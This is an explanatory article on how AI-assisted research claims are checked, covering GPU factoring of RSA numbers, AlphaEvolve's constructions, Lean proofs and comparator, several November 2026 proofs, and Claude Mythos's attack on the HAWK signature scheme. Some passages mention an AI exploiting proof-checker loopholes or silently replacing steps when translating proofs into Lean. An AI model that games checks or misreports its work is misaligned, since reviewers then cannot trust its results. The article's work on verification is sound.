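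The number field sieve does the same thing on a vast scale. It also works in two number systems at once, which keeps the numbers that have to split into small primes much smaller. The computation has four main stages:

1. **Polynomial selection.** The software searches for two polynomials that have a common root modulo $n$. They define the two number systems, and a good pair saves a great deal of work later. The pair that one team chose for RSA-155 in 1999 yielded relations at about 13.5 times the rate of a random choice.
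2. **Sieving.** The software puts pairs of whole numbers into both polynomials and looks for pairs where both results split into small primes. Each success is a relation, like a row in the table above.
3. **Linear algebra.** The software removes duplicates, merges relations and records in a huge matrix which primes appear an odd number of times in each. It then finds a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times.
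4. **Square root.** The software multiplies the chosen relations together and takes square roots to get $x$ and $y$. If their difference gives only a trivial divisor, such as 1, it tries another combination. The team that factored RSA-130 in 1996 succeeded on the third try.

According to kjfriedo's report of Lu's technical account, sieving for RSA-260 produced about 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were unique. The matrix had about 656 million rows and 98.4 billion non-zero entries, an average of 150 per row. The 1999 factorization of RSA-155 needed about 125 million relations and a matrix of 6.7 million rows, so Lu's matrix had nearly a hundred times as many rows.

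None of these stages was new in 2026. *The Number Field Sieve*, a set of university lecture slides, dates both the general version of the algorithm and lattice sieving, the kind of sieving Lu used, to 1990–1993. It dates block Wiedemann, a standard method for the linear algebra, to 1994. Lu and Weis both started from CADO-NFS, an open-source program whose development began in 2007.

Graphics processors had also been used for factoring before. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes a system in which one GPU handled part of the search for relations. Sieving finds the small primes in a candidate, and the software then has to factor what is left. The GPU did this for several ordinary processors while they continued sieving. In July 2026, seven weeks before Lu's post, Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, ran an entire factorization of RSA-155 on GPUs. They used the quadratic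 sieve, an older method that suits smaller numbers, and RSA-155 has only 512 bits. Lu's advance was to make the number field sieve run efficiently on GPUs for a number 350 bits longer.

### The reported work of Devin and Claude

According to kjfriedo, Lu's project moved the most demanding parts of the computation to GPUs, including the lattice sieving and the linear algebra. Lu's breakdown also includes GPU time for polynomial selection. Devin's help with the GPU code could mean anything from fixing a few bugs to writing most of the program, and the summary doesn't show how Lu and Devin divided the work at each stage.

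Reports give less detail about Claude's role. Weis writes that he factored RSA-896 "with Claude". A Japanese summary, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), gives a fuller version of his account, in which Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs and managed the computation for ten days. The computation ran as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs. Weis did not claim to have made the algorithm meaningfully faster, and technews does not list the stages that Claude moved to GPUs.

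These descriptions allow very different accounts of Claude's role. The headline on the Japanese summary says that Claude factored the number, while Weis's sentence says that Weis did, with Claude's help. The same summary speculates that Claude contributed tedious "glue" work rather than clever design. That could be right, but rewriting a sieve to run well on thousands of GPUs can take a lot of design, and the factors are equally consistent with either view.

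By contrast, the main claim of a result from November is about a method and its cost. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. Even if the researchers published the factors of a 1024-bit number, outsiders could not tell from them how much the new method had saved.

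### Evidence for the method and the AI's share

Other materials from a project can provide evidence about the method, the AI's share of the work, the time and the cost.

Relation files would be the best evidence for the method, because each relation can be checked on its own. An auditor could pick a thousand at random, put each pair of numbers into the two polynomials and check that the results factor into small primes. Knowing the factors of RSA-260 gives no obvious shortcut to finding relations, so billions of valid ones would be strong evidence that somebody had done the sieving. They would not show who did it, on what machines or with how much help from an AI. The files would also be awkward to share, since Lu's unique relations alone would fill about 830 gigabytes at an assumed 100 bytes each.

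The modified code would help others check both the method and the cost. They could run it on a smaller number, such as RSA-100, a common benchmark, and measure its speed on their own processors. That would make a cost estimate for RSA-260 easier to judge, although speed on a small number doesn't carry over exactly to a large one. Computer logs would record which processors ran and when. An author could edit such logs, so they are more convincing when an outside cloud provider holds a matching record.

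Of these materials, only agent transcripts are direct evidence of how much the AI contributed. They would show, for instance, whether Lu told Devin how to reorganize the sieve's memory or Devin worked it out. A complete set could also show how many approaches failed. But the developer would choose where the published record begins, as with Google DeepMind's interaction cards.

Lu and Weis have published the factors, and Lu has also published a technical account with his relation counts and matrix size. CADO-NFS was already public. Weis's page has no code, logs or transcripts, though technews reports that he promised more details. kjfriedo's summary of Lu's account also lists no published GPU code, relation files or transcripts. The team behind the previous record was more open in that it used open-source software throughout and set up a public repository with the information others would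 need to reproduce its work on RSA-240.

### Constructions as certificates

An explicit construction can also serve as a certificate, because it proves by example that something is possible. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced several mathematical constructions. Its language models write many variants of a program, an automatic scorer tests them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.

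One example is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the best known at the time. The certificate is a list of 593 points. To check it, a computer calculates the distances between all 175,528 pairs of points and confirms that none is too short. This proves that 593 balls fit, but it doesn't rule out a larger arrangement.

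AlphaEvolve's best-known construction is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1.

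Saving one multiplication in 49 adds up when a program splits a large matrix into blocks, splits those blocks again, and so on. The number of multiplications for an $n \times n$ matrix grows roughly as $n^{2.807}$ with Strassen's method and roughly as $n^{2.792}$ with the new scheme.

The scheme is easy to check. It consists of 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum from the second, and a rule for combining the products into the 16 entries of the answer. A computer can expand these expressions and compare the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the definition of matrix multiplication, which requires 64 of them to equal 1 and the rest 0. Google DeepMind published its constructions in an online notebook, so outsiders could run the check themselves.

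Whether AlphaEvolve was first is a harder question. Google DeepMind described the scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" in 56 years. Yet the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd had published a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper. He used the identity

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1 + b_2)(a_2 + b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2.$$

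Each entry of the answer is a sum of four terms, which takes two new multiplications with the identity, so the 16 entries need 32. The products $a_1a_2$ depend only on a row of the first matrix, and the products $b_1b_2$ only on a column of the second, so one can calculate them once and reuse them. Each set of products adds eight multiplications, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

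AlphaEvolve's result still has value despite these older methods because, unlike Winograd's, its method can be applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a matrix. Multiplying out the right-hand side of Winograd's identity gives $b_2a_2$ where the left-hand side has $a_2b_2$. These are equal for numbers, but generally not for blocks. In AlphaEvolve's method, every product has entries of the first matrix on the left and entries of the second on the right, so it also works for blocks.

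The accurate claim is therefore that AlphaEvolve found the first 48-multiplication scheme for complex 4 × 4 matrices that also works on blocks. A news report that calls it only "the first method with 48 multiplications" is wrong, even though the scheme passes all 4,096 comparisons. To spot the error, a reader has to know the papers from 1968 and 1970.

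## Machine-checked proofs

A computer can confirm AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme with 4,096 comparisons, but proving that there are infinitely many primes takes an argument, because no number of comparisons would be enough. For most of history, the only way to check an argument was to read it. A proof assistant is a program that can check one. Somebody first has to write out the argument in a formal language, which, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), means going down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

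*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Lean's reference manual, the aim was to combine automation with a small logical core that other people could reimplement.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This short example uses the number 8,051 from the previous section:

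```
def n : Nat := 8051
theorem n_factors : 83 * 97 = n := by decide
```

In English, the code means "Let n be the natural number 8,051. Theorem n_factors: 83 times 97 equals n. Proof: by calculation." In the second line, the statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`.

The word `decide` calls a tactic, a small program that writes out the detailed proof. Lean then passes the proof to its kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms, earlier theorems and rules of logic. If someone changes 97 to 98, Lean reports an error.

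Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether it came from a tactic, a mathematician or an AI model that made many attempts. Lean is therefore well suited to AI-assisted results, because people can check a proof without trusting the model that produced it.

Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. They also normally rely on three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets them treat different objects as the same, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

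When the kernel accepts a theorem, the formal statement follows from the axioms. However, Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that the software cannot check whether that statement is the one the author intended.

### What readers still have to inspect

A statement gap is a difference between what a formal statement means and what people take it to mean. For example, someone who wants to prove in Lean that 8,051 is not prime might write "there are natural numbers a and b whose product is 8,051". Lean will accept a proof that takes a = 1 and b = 8,051, but the same kind of statement is true of every prime, because it doesn't require both numbers to be greater than 1.

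To rule out a gap of this kind, a reader has to ask:

- Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper or announcement?
- Do its terms have their standard definitions?
- Does the proof contain gaps, or depend on extra axioms?
- Which of the paper's results does the Lean code cover?

Mistakes in a formal statement can be tiny, as in an example the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof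 of the wrong statement.

Definitions can take much longer to inspect than the statement that uses them. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The final statement is a few lines long, but according to Buzzard it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This inference is sensible, because a random error in the definitions would usually make the classification false, but it provides less certainty than the kernel's check of the proof.

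An author can leave a gap openly by writing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but still lets later theorems use the unproved one. Adding an axiom can have a similar effect, because someone who adds the theorem itself as an axiom can then prove it in one line.

What the code covers matters most when a company publishes many results at once. About 290 of the papers in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 came with Lean code, and Buzzard estimates that the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code stops at Corollary 5.4. A reader who sees "with Lean proof" beside the title could easily assume that the code covers the conjecture.

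The same question arose on 5 December, after OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spaces that match a sphere in their topology but differ from it in their smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the Lean proof supplies one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many. Readers have to judge that claim from the written argument.

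A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can repair or replace a faulty step without any note of the change, and Lean accepts the result if the new step is valid. The theorem is still proved, but the kernel has checked only the Lean argument, so mathematicians who want to reuse a method from the written proof can't rely on that check.

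### Axiom listing and comparator

Lean's guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit weaknesses in the software. As a precaution, it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, because a model pushed to produce a proof might find a loophole instead. The guide describes a series of increasingly strong checks.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
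|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | A missing step in this theorem | A missing step in an earlier theorem |
| Axiom listing | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the proof | Code that adds a theorem without showing it to the kernel |
| lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Code that changes the meaning of the statement or attacks the computer |
| Comparator | Altered statements, forbidden axioms and hostile code | A wrong statement in the trusted file, or a bug that affects every kernel used |

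The Lean command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that the theorem's proof depends on. If the output lists only the three standard axioms, the proof has no gaps. If it includes `sorryAx`, the theorem or something it depends on contains a `sorry`.

Comparator does more. Lean's *Comparator* describes a test with two files:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a **challenge** file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof.
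2. The author of the proof supplies a **solution** file with the same statement and a full proof.
3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports them as plain data.
4. It compares the two statements, including every definition that they depend on.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to one or more kernels.

The only human work left is to read the challenge file and whatever it imports, which may be a few lines if the file uses only Mathlib's definitions. Comparator gives less protection when the challenge leaves a blank for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false". A solver could answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that it is equivalent to itself. A person has to read the answer to catch this.

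Checking a proof with several kernels guards against errors in any one of them. This became a practical concern in 2026, when AI models got much better at finding software bugs and people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the Lean community then expanded its collection of checkers, which now number 36. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to.

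A proof's size can also be an obstacle to checking it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Erdős problems 124 and 728

Two problems from Bloom's website show how a statement can go wrong before anyone writes it in Lean.

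Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Choose several different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, each at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because subtracting 1 from each and adding the reciprocals gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power used at most once.

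The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, 3, 4 and 7 each contribute a 1, and their powers, in increasing order, begin 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. Each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. For example, the entries before 16 add up to 26. Brown's criterion, a known result, then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of entries.

The general proof is hardly longer. Let $x$ be the next entry, and let $d^m$ be the first power of $d$ that has not yet appeared, so $d^m \ge x$. The earlier powers of $d$ add up to

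$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\ge\frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all the chosen numbers gives at least $x-1$, because the fractions $1/(d-1)$ add up to at least 1. So $x$ is at most 1 more than the running total.

Without the 1s, the running total falls short by $r$, and the argument fails. With 3, 4 and 7, for instance, one cannot make 5, 6, 8 or 15. The question is then whether such exceptions eventually stop. The chosen numbers must also have no common factor, since powers of even numbers, for example, can only add up to even numbers.

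Stefan Burr, Erdős and two colleagues posed this harder version in the 1990s. When Erdős repeated the problem elsewhere, he left out the condition that excludes the 1s. In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal version of the easier wording to Aristotle, a system for writing Lean proofs made by the start-up Harmonic. Aristotle proved it, and people on social media celebrated the solution of a problem open for decades.

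The proof was correct and answered a question that Erdős had published, but it did not answer the harder question. Comparator could not have detected this, because the formal statement matched the written one. People who knew the original paper noticed that the written statement was missing a condition.

The statement of Problem 728 had to be corrected before the problem was worth solving. It comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. The problem is to find infinitely many triples of whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Both $a$ and $b$ must be at least some fixed fraction of $n$, and $a+b$ must exceed $n$ by more than a multiple of $\log n$.

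As written, the problem has a trivial answer. If $b = n$, then $a!\,b!$ and $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ are equal, so one divides the other. In that case, $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by $a$, which is far larger than $\log n$. Contributors to Bloom's website concluded that Erdős must have wanted the excess to be comparable to $\log n$, which rules out the trivial solutions.

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, whose announcement about Problem 333 had collapsed at Christmas, used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle to solve the repaired version. Their Lean proof shows that for any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$ there are infinitely many solutions with

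$$C_1\log n < a+b-n < C_2\log n.$$

The solutions sought in the proof have the form $a = m$, $b = m+k$ and $n = 2m$. In a small example, $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and $n = 6$, so 3! × 5! is 720, which divides 6! × 2!, or 1,440.

Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous and said it was true to the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. The AI systems found the proof, but people had worked out what the question should be, which qualifies the claim of autonomy.

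### Three proofs from November 2026

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero have real part 1/2, apart from a known series of exceptions. This controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

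The formal statement was unusually trustworthy because it was already part of Mathlib and experts in number theory had examined it. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had a chance to shape it to suit the proof. In English, the statement is that if zeta of $s$ is 0, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. In Lean, the exceptions have the form −2(n + 1), where the "+ 1" is needed because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The same detail makes the careless version of Fermat's theorem false.

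Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the early checks, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. His log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors on the day of the release and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the complete proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. Sutherland also published the exported proof and instructions for checking it, so other people could run the same programs without any AI. This addresses the possible objection that using Claude Code to check a proof made with Claude is circular.

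Dozens of people compiled the code. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Volunteers had written a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The certificate lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. According to Maier, that kernel had accepted every module individually but was still checking the full export the next morning. Several independent kernels had accepted the whole proof by then, so this discrepancy in the record gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

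Alpöge's release also proves a generalized form of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no ready-made statement for all of this. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks the release's own statements clause by clause and finds that two of them depend on a strict inequality. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make them false, because they would then include genuine zeros that don't lie on the required line. The name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" often also covers wider families of functions, which the proof doesn't address.

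**VP and VNP.** On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both formulas add up many more products, some of which have a minus sign in the determinant. The determinant can be calculated quickly using only addition and multiplication, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be calculated quickly in this way, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

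In *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Faisal (2026) reports that the release consisted of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. Anthropic attributes the discovery, the paper and the Lean proof to the same model, an internal research version of Claude, and says its staff helped improve the presentation. Alpöge's main theorem, by contrast, used a statement that other people had written.

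This theorem needs careful wording, because a claim that the permanent is always hard to calculate would be false. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus signs make no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to calculate. Claude's paper covers every such system, and for these cases a proof has to use a different formula from VNP, as a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), explains. A reader checking the Lean statement would first look at how it defines VNP.

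OpenAI posted its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, with about 440,000 lines of Lean and a different line of argument. Because the two companies reached the same conclusion separately, it is less likely that either used a definition that accidentally made the problem easy. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described both simply as proofs. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) noted on the same day, 25 November, that no human mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's. These descriptions are compatible because the kernel had checked the reasoning, while people still had to compare the definitions with Valiant's. Early accounts give much less detail about outside reruns and running times than early accounts of the Riemann proof did.

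OpenAI's result of 24 November is about the fast Fourier transform, a method that phones and medical scanners constantly use to split signals into frequencies. It takes about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. OpenAI proved that the minimum for any method is close to $N\sqrt{\log N}$. More exactly, every method needs at least a constant times $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations, and for any small positive $\varepsilon$ some method needs only about $N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$.

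OpenAI wrote the formal statement itself, in a challenge file for comparator that it released with a 41-page paper and the Lean proof. Maier (2026) read the challenge file and found that it matches the paper's main theorems, as reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The formalization leaves out a corollary about multiplying polynomials.

Within a day, a blogger known as Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no gaps or extra axioms, and all 241 relevant definitions and other constants matched the challenge. To test the check itself, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the software rejected the altered version. The official sandbox needs Linux, so this was not a full comparator run. Ikesan used only Lean's standard kernel and had to apply four compatibility patches by hand. These limits matter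 less for a proof from a known company than for one from an anonymous competitor, but running a second kernel would be an easy improvement.

### Should a formal proof come before the announcement?

There is a good case for asking AI companies to publish a machine-checked proof before they announce a theorem. Companies can produce written proofs much faster than experts can read them, and a proof assistant's kernel doesn't become less accurate as it checks more proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Trying to formalize the proofs would have exposed the error before publication.

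On 20 November, the day Alpöge released his Lean files, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. One mathematician had been reading the draft for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The community certified the Lean proof in about a day, though it was thousands of times longer than a typical paper when measured in pages of prose.

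Formalization also takes much less work than it used to. In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof together with its written Navier–Stokes proof. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes this as a striking change from the tedious work of earlier years. The model that found the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also formalized each of them. Taylor provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

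Still, a strict rule would have delayed some of the best mathematics. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and other mathematicians soon built on it. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the full Lean version came only in September 2026 and followed a written account from 1995. Formal proofs are usually much longer than written ones. Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of their lengths the de Bruijn factor and suggests that it is especially large in theoretical computer science. Anthropic's VP and VNP proof has more than a thousand lines of Lean for each page of the paper.

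A deadline could also encourage bad formalization. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage. A company in a hurry might write definitions that suit one theorem but are useless for the next, or publish code that covers only a minor lemma so that it can advertise the whole paper as "Lean-verified".

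Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Alpöge acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of his own proof, and nobody else could explain it from beginning to end when he released it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts theorems that Lean has verified but regards doing so as an appeal to authority, since he hasn't convinced himself by studying the argument. This is a strong objection to stopping once a Lean file exists, but a weaker one to requiring the file at the start, because mathematicians can study an argument with more confidence once they know that the theorem is true.

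A more workable rule would apply only to theorems and let authors announce a result without a full Lean proof if they clearly label it as unformalized. They could still publish the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, so that outsiders can look for a statement gap early.

No such rule could cover most research outside mathematics, because nobody can derive from axioms what Lu's computation cost or whether a drug works. Even the Fourier transform theorem doesn't establish whether the new method is faster in practice. Its model counts additions and multiplications but ignores the time a computer spends moving data, which dominates in real programs. The new method divides the old operation count by roughly $\sqrt{\log N}$. For a signal of a million samples, Maier puts this factor at about 4.5, which is the gain at best, before allowing for constants that the paper doesn't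 give. Someone would have to write the program and time it to find out whether any of that gain is achievable.

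## Review by outside experts

Most research arguments come with neither a certificate nor a formal proof, so someone who knows the field has to read them. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a 63-page paper describing a quantum attack on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers were building new encryption schemes on lattice problems because they expected them to be hard even for quantum computers. According to Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), Chen's attack would have broken nearly all schemes of one advanced type and come much closer to threatening the ones the US government had approved. Eight days later Hongxun Wu of Berkeley and Thomas Vidick of the Weizmann Institute independently found a small mistake on page 37 that invalidated the attack.

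Wu and Vidick tested the argument itself. Expert readers can also judge whether a result is new and important, which no proof assistant can do. But such experts are scarce. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, guessed that only a few of his colleagues could follow all the details of Chen's work, and he did not count himself among them.

### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including Martin Hairer and Daniel Spielman, ran First Proof, an experiment that tested how well AI models could answer ten questions from the mathematicians' own unpublished research. Readers had to mark the models' answers by hand. The mathematicians posted their own answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, so no model could find them online before then. Everybody knew that there were ten questions, so a company could not leave any out unnoticed.

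Marking was difficult even with the answers available, because most of the questions called for a proof, and a correct proof can take a completely different route from the one the question's author had in mind. OpenAI first judged that six of its model's attempts had a high chance of being correct. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' comments, it concluded that its proof for Problem 2 was wrong, which left five. The company also acknowledged that for some problems its staff had picked the best of several attempts.

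Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia offered solutions to six problems, including Problem 2. Most of the experts the company consulted judged all six correct, but they disagreed about Problem 8. A score of "six out of ten" can therefore depend on which experts read the proofs and how the company counts a split verdict. Both companies published their attempts in full, which at least lets other mathematicians reassess them.

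### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is authentic. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for additional signature schemes that would resist such a computer. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK was the only one of the nine that used lattices.

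A tiny example gives the idea behind HAWK. Suppose the private key is a pair of arrows on squared paper, (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key is a table of their inner products, which one gets by multiplying matching coordinates and adding:

- first arrow with itself: 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5
- first arrow with second: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3
- second arrow with itself: 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2

An attacker who sees only 5, 3 and 2 has to find arrows with whole-number coordinates that match those values. With two coordinates this takes a minute, since 5 is 4 + 1 and 2 is 1 + 1. But in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use, each arrow has 1,024 coordinates. The attacker doesn't need the original arrows, because any short ones that match the table can sign messages equally well.

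On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found a much faster way to do this. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved in 2025 that a suitable symmetry of the lattice would roughly halve the size of the problem, but nobody knew of one that worked for HAWK. Mythos found one. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes the attack that follows from it:

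1. The attacker uses the public key to compute a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original. One of its shortest arrows encodes how the symmetry acts on the secret key.
2. The attacker finds that arrow with standard methods. For HAWK-512, the hardest step is an exact search for a shortest arrow in 257 dimensions.
3. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns the arrow into a working signing key.

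By the measure HAWK's designers used, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from $2^{150}$ to at most $2^{108}$ for HAWK-512, and from $2^{288}$ to at most $2^{182}$ for HAWK-1024. Both attacks still require far too much computation to carry out.

The released code attacks only HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers provided as a target. According to The Hacker News, its expected running time is about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with NIST's own reference software. The signature is a certificate, like a factor of RSA-260, because anyone can check it whether or not they accept the mathematics behind the attack.

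A forged HAWK-256 signature doesn't prove the estimates for the larger versions, so someone had to check the argument behind them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. On the day of the announcement, Stephen Weis, who had worked on the attack with Zygimantas Straznickas, posted it to NIST's public mailing list. Within about five hours, the cryptographer Daniel Apon replied that he had checked it independently and it held up.

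The next day the HAWK team withdrew the scheme. They confirmed that the attack roughly halves the "block size", the main measure of how hard the lattice problem is. Doubling the parameters would have restored the lost security but made HAWK uncompetitive, since its main attraction was efficiency.

Qtonic Quantum (2026) counted roughly 17 hours between Weis's post and the withdrawal, and warned against mistaking this for the time the evaluation took. The designers had been able to study the attack for weeks. They also had more reason than anyone to find a flaw in it, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a neutral reader's would have been.

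Some further support came from a weaker attack on HAWK, posted by Hengyi Luo, that used a different mechanism. GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance. An anonymous preprint of the work was dated 17 July, before Anthropic's announcement.

The designers confirmed the mathematics, but the account of how Mythos found it comes from Anthropic. The company reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at its customer prices. It says several copies of the model worked together, and the key idea survived only because one copy pursued it after another had rejected it as infeasible. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas.

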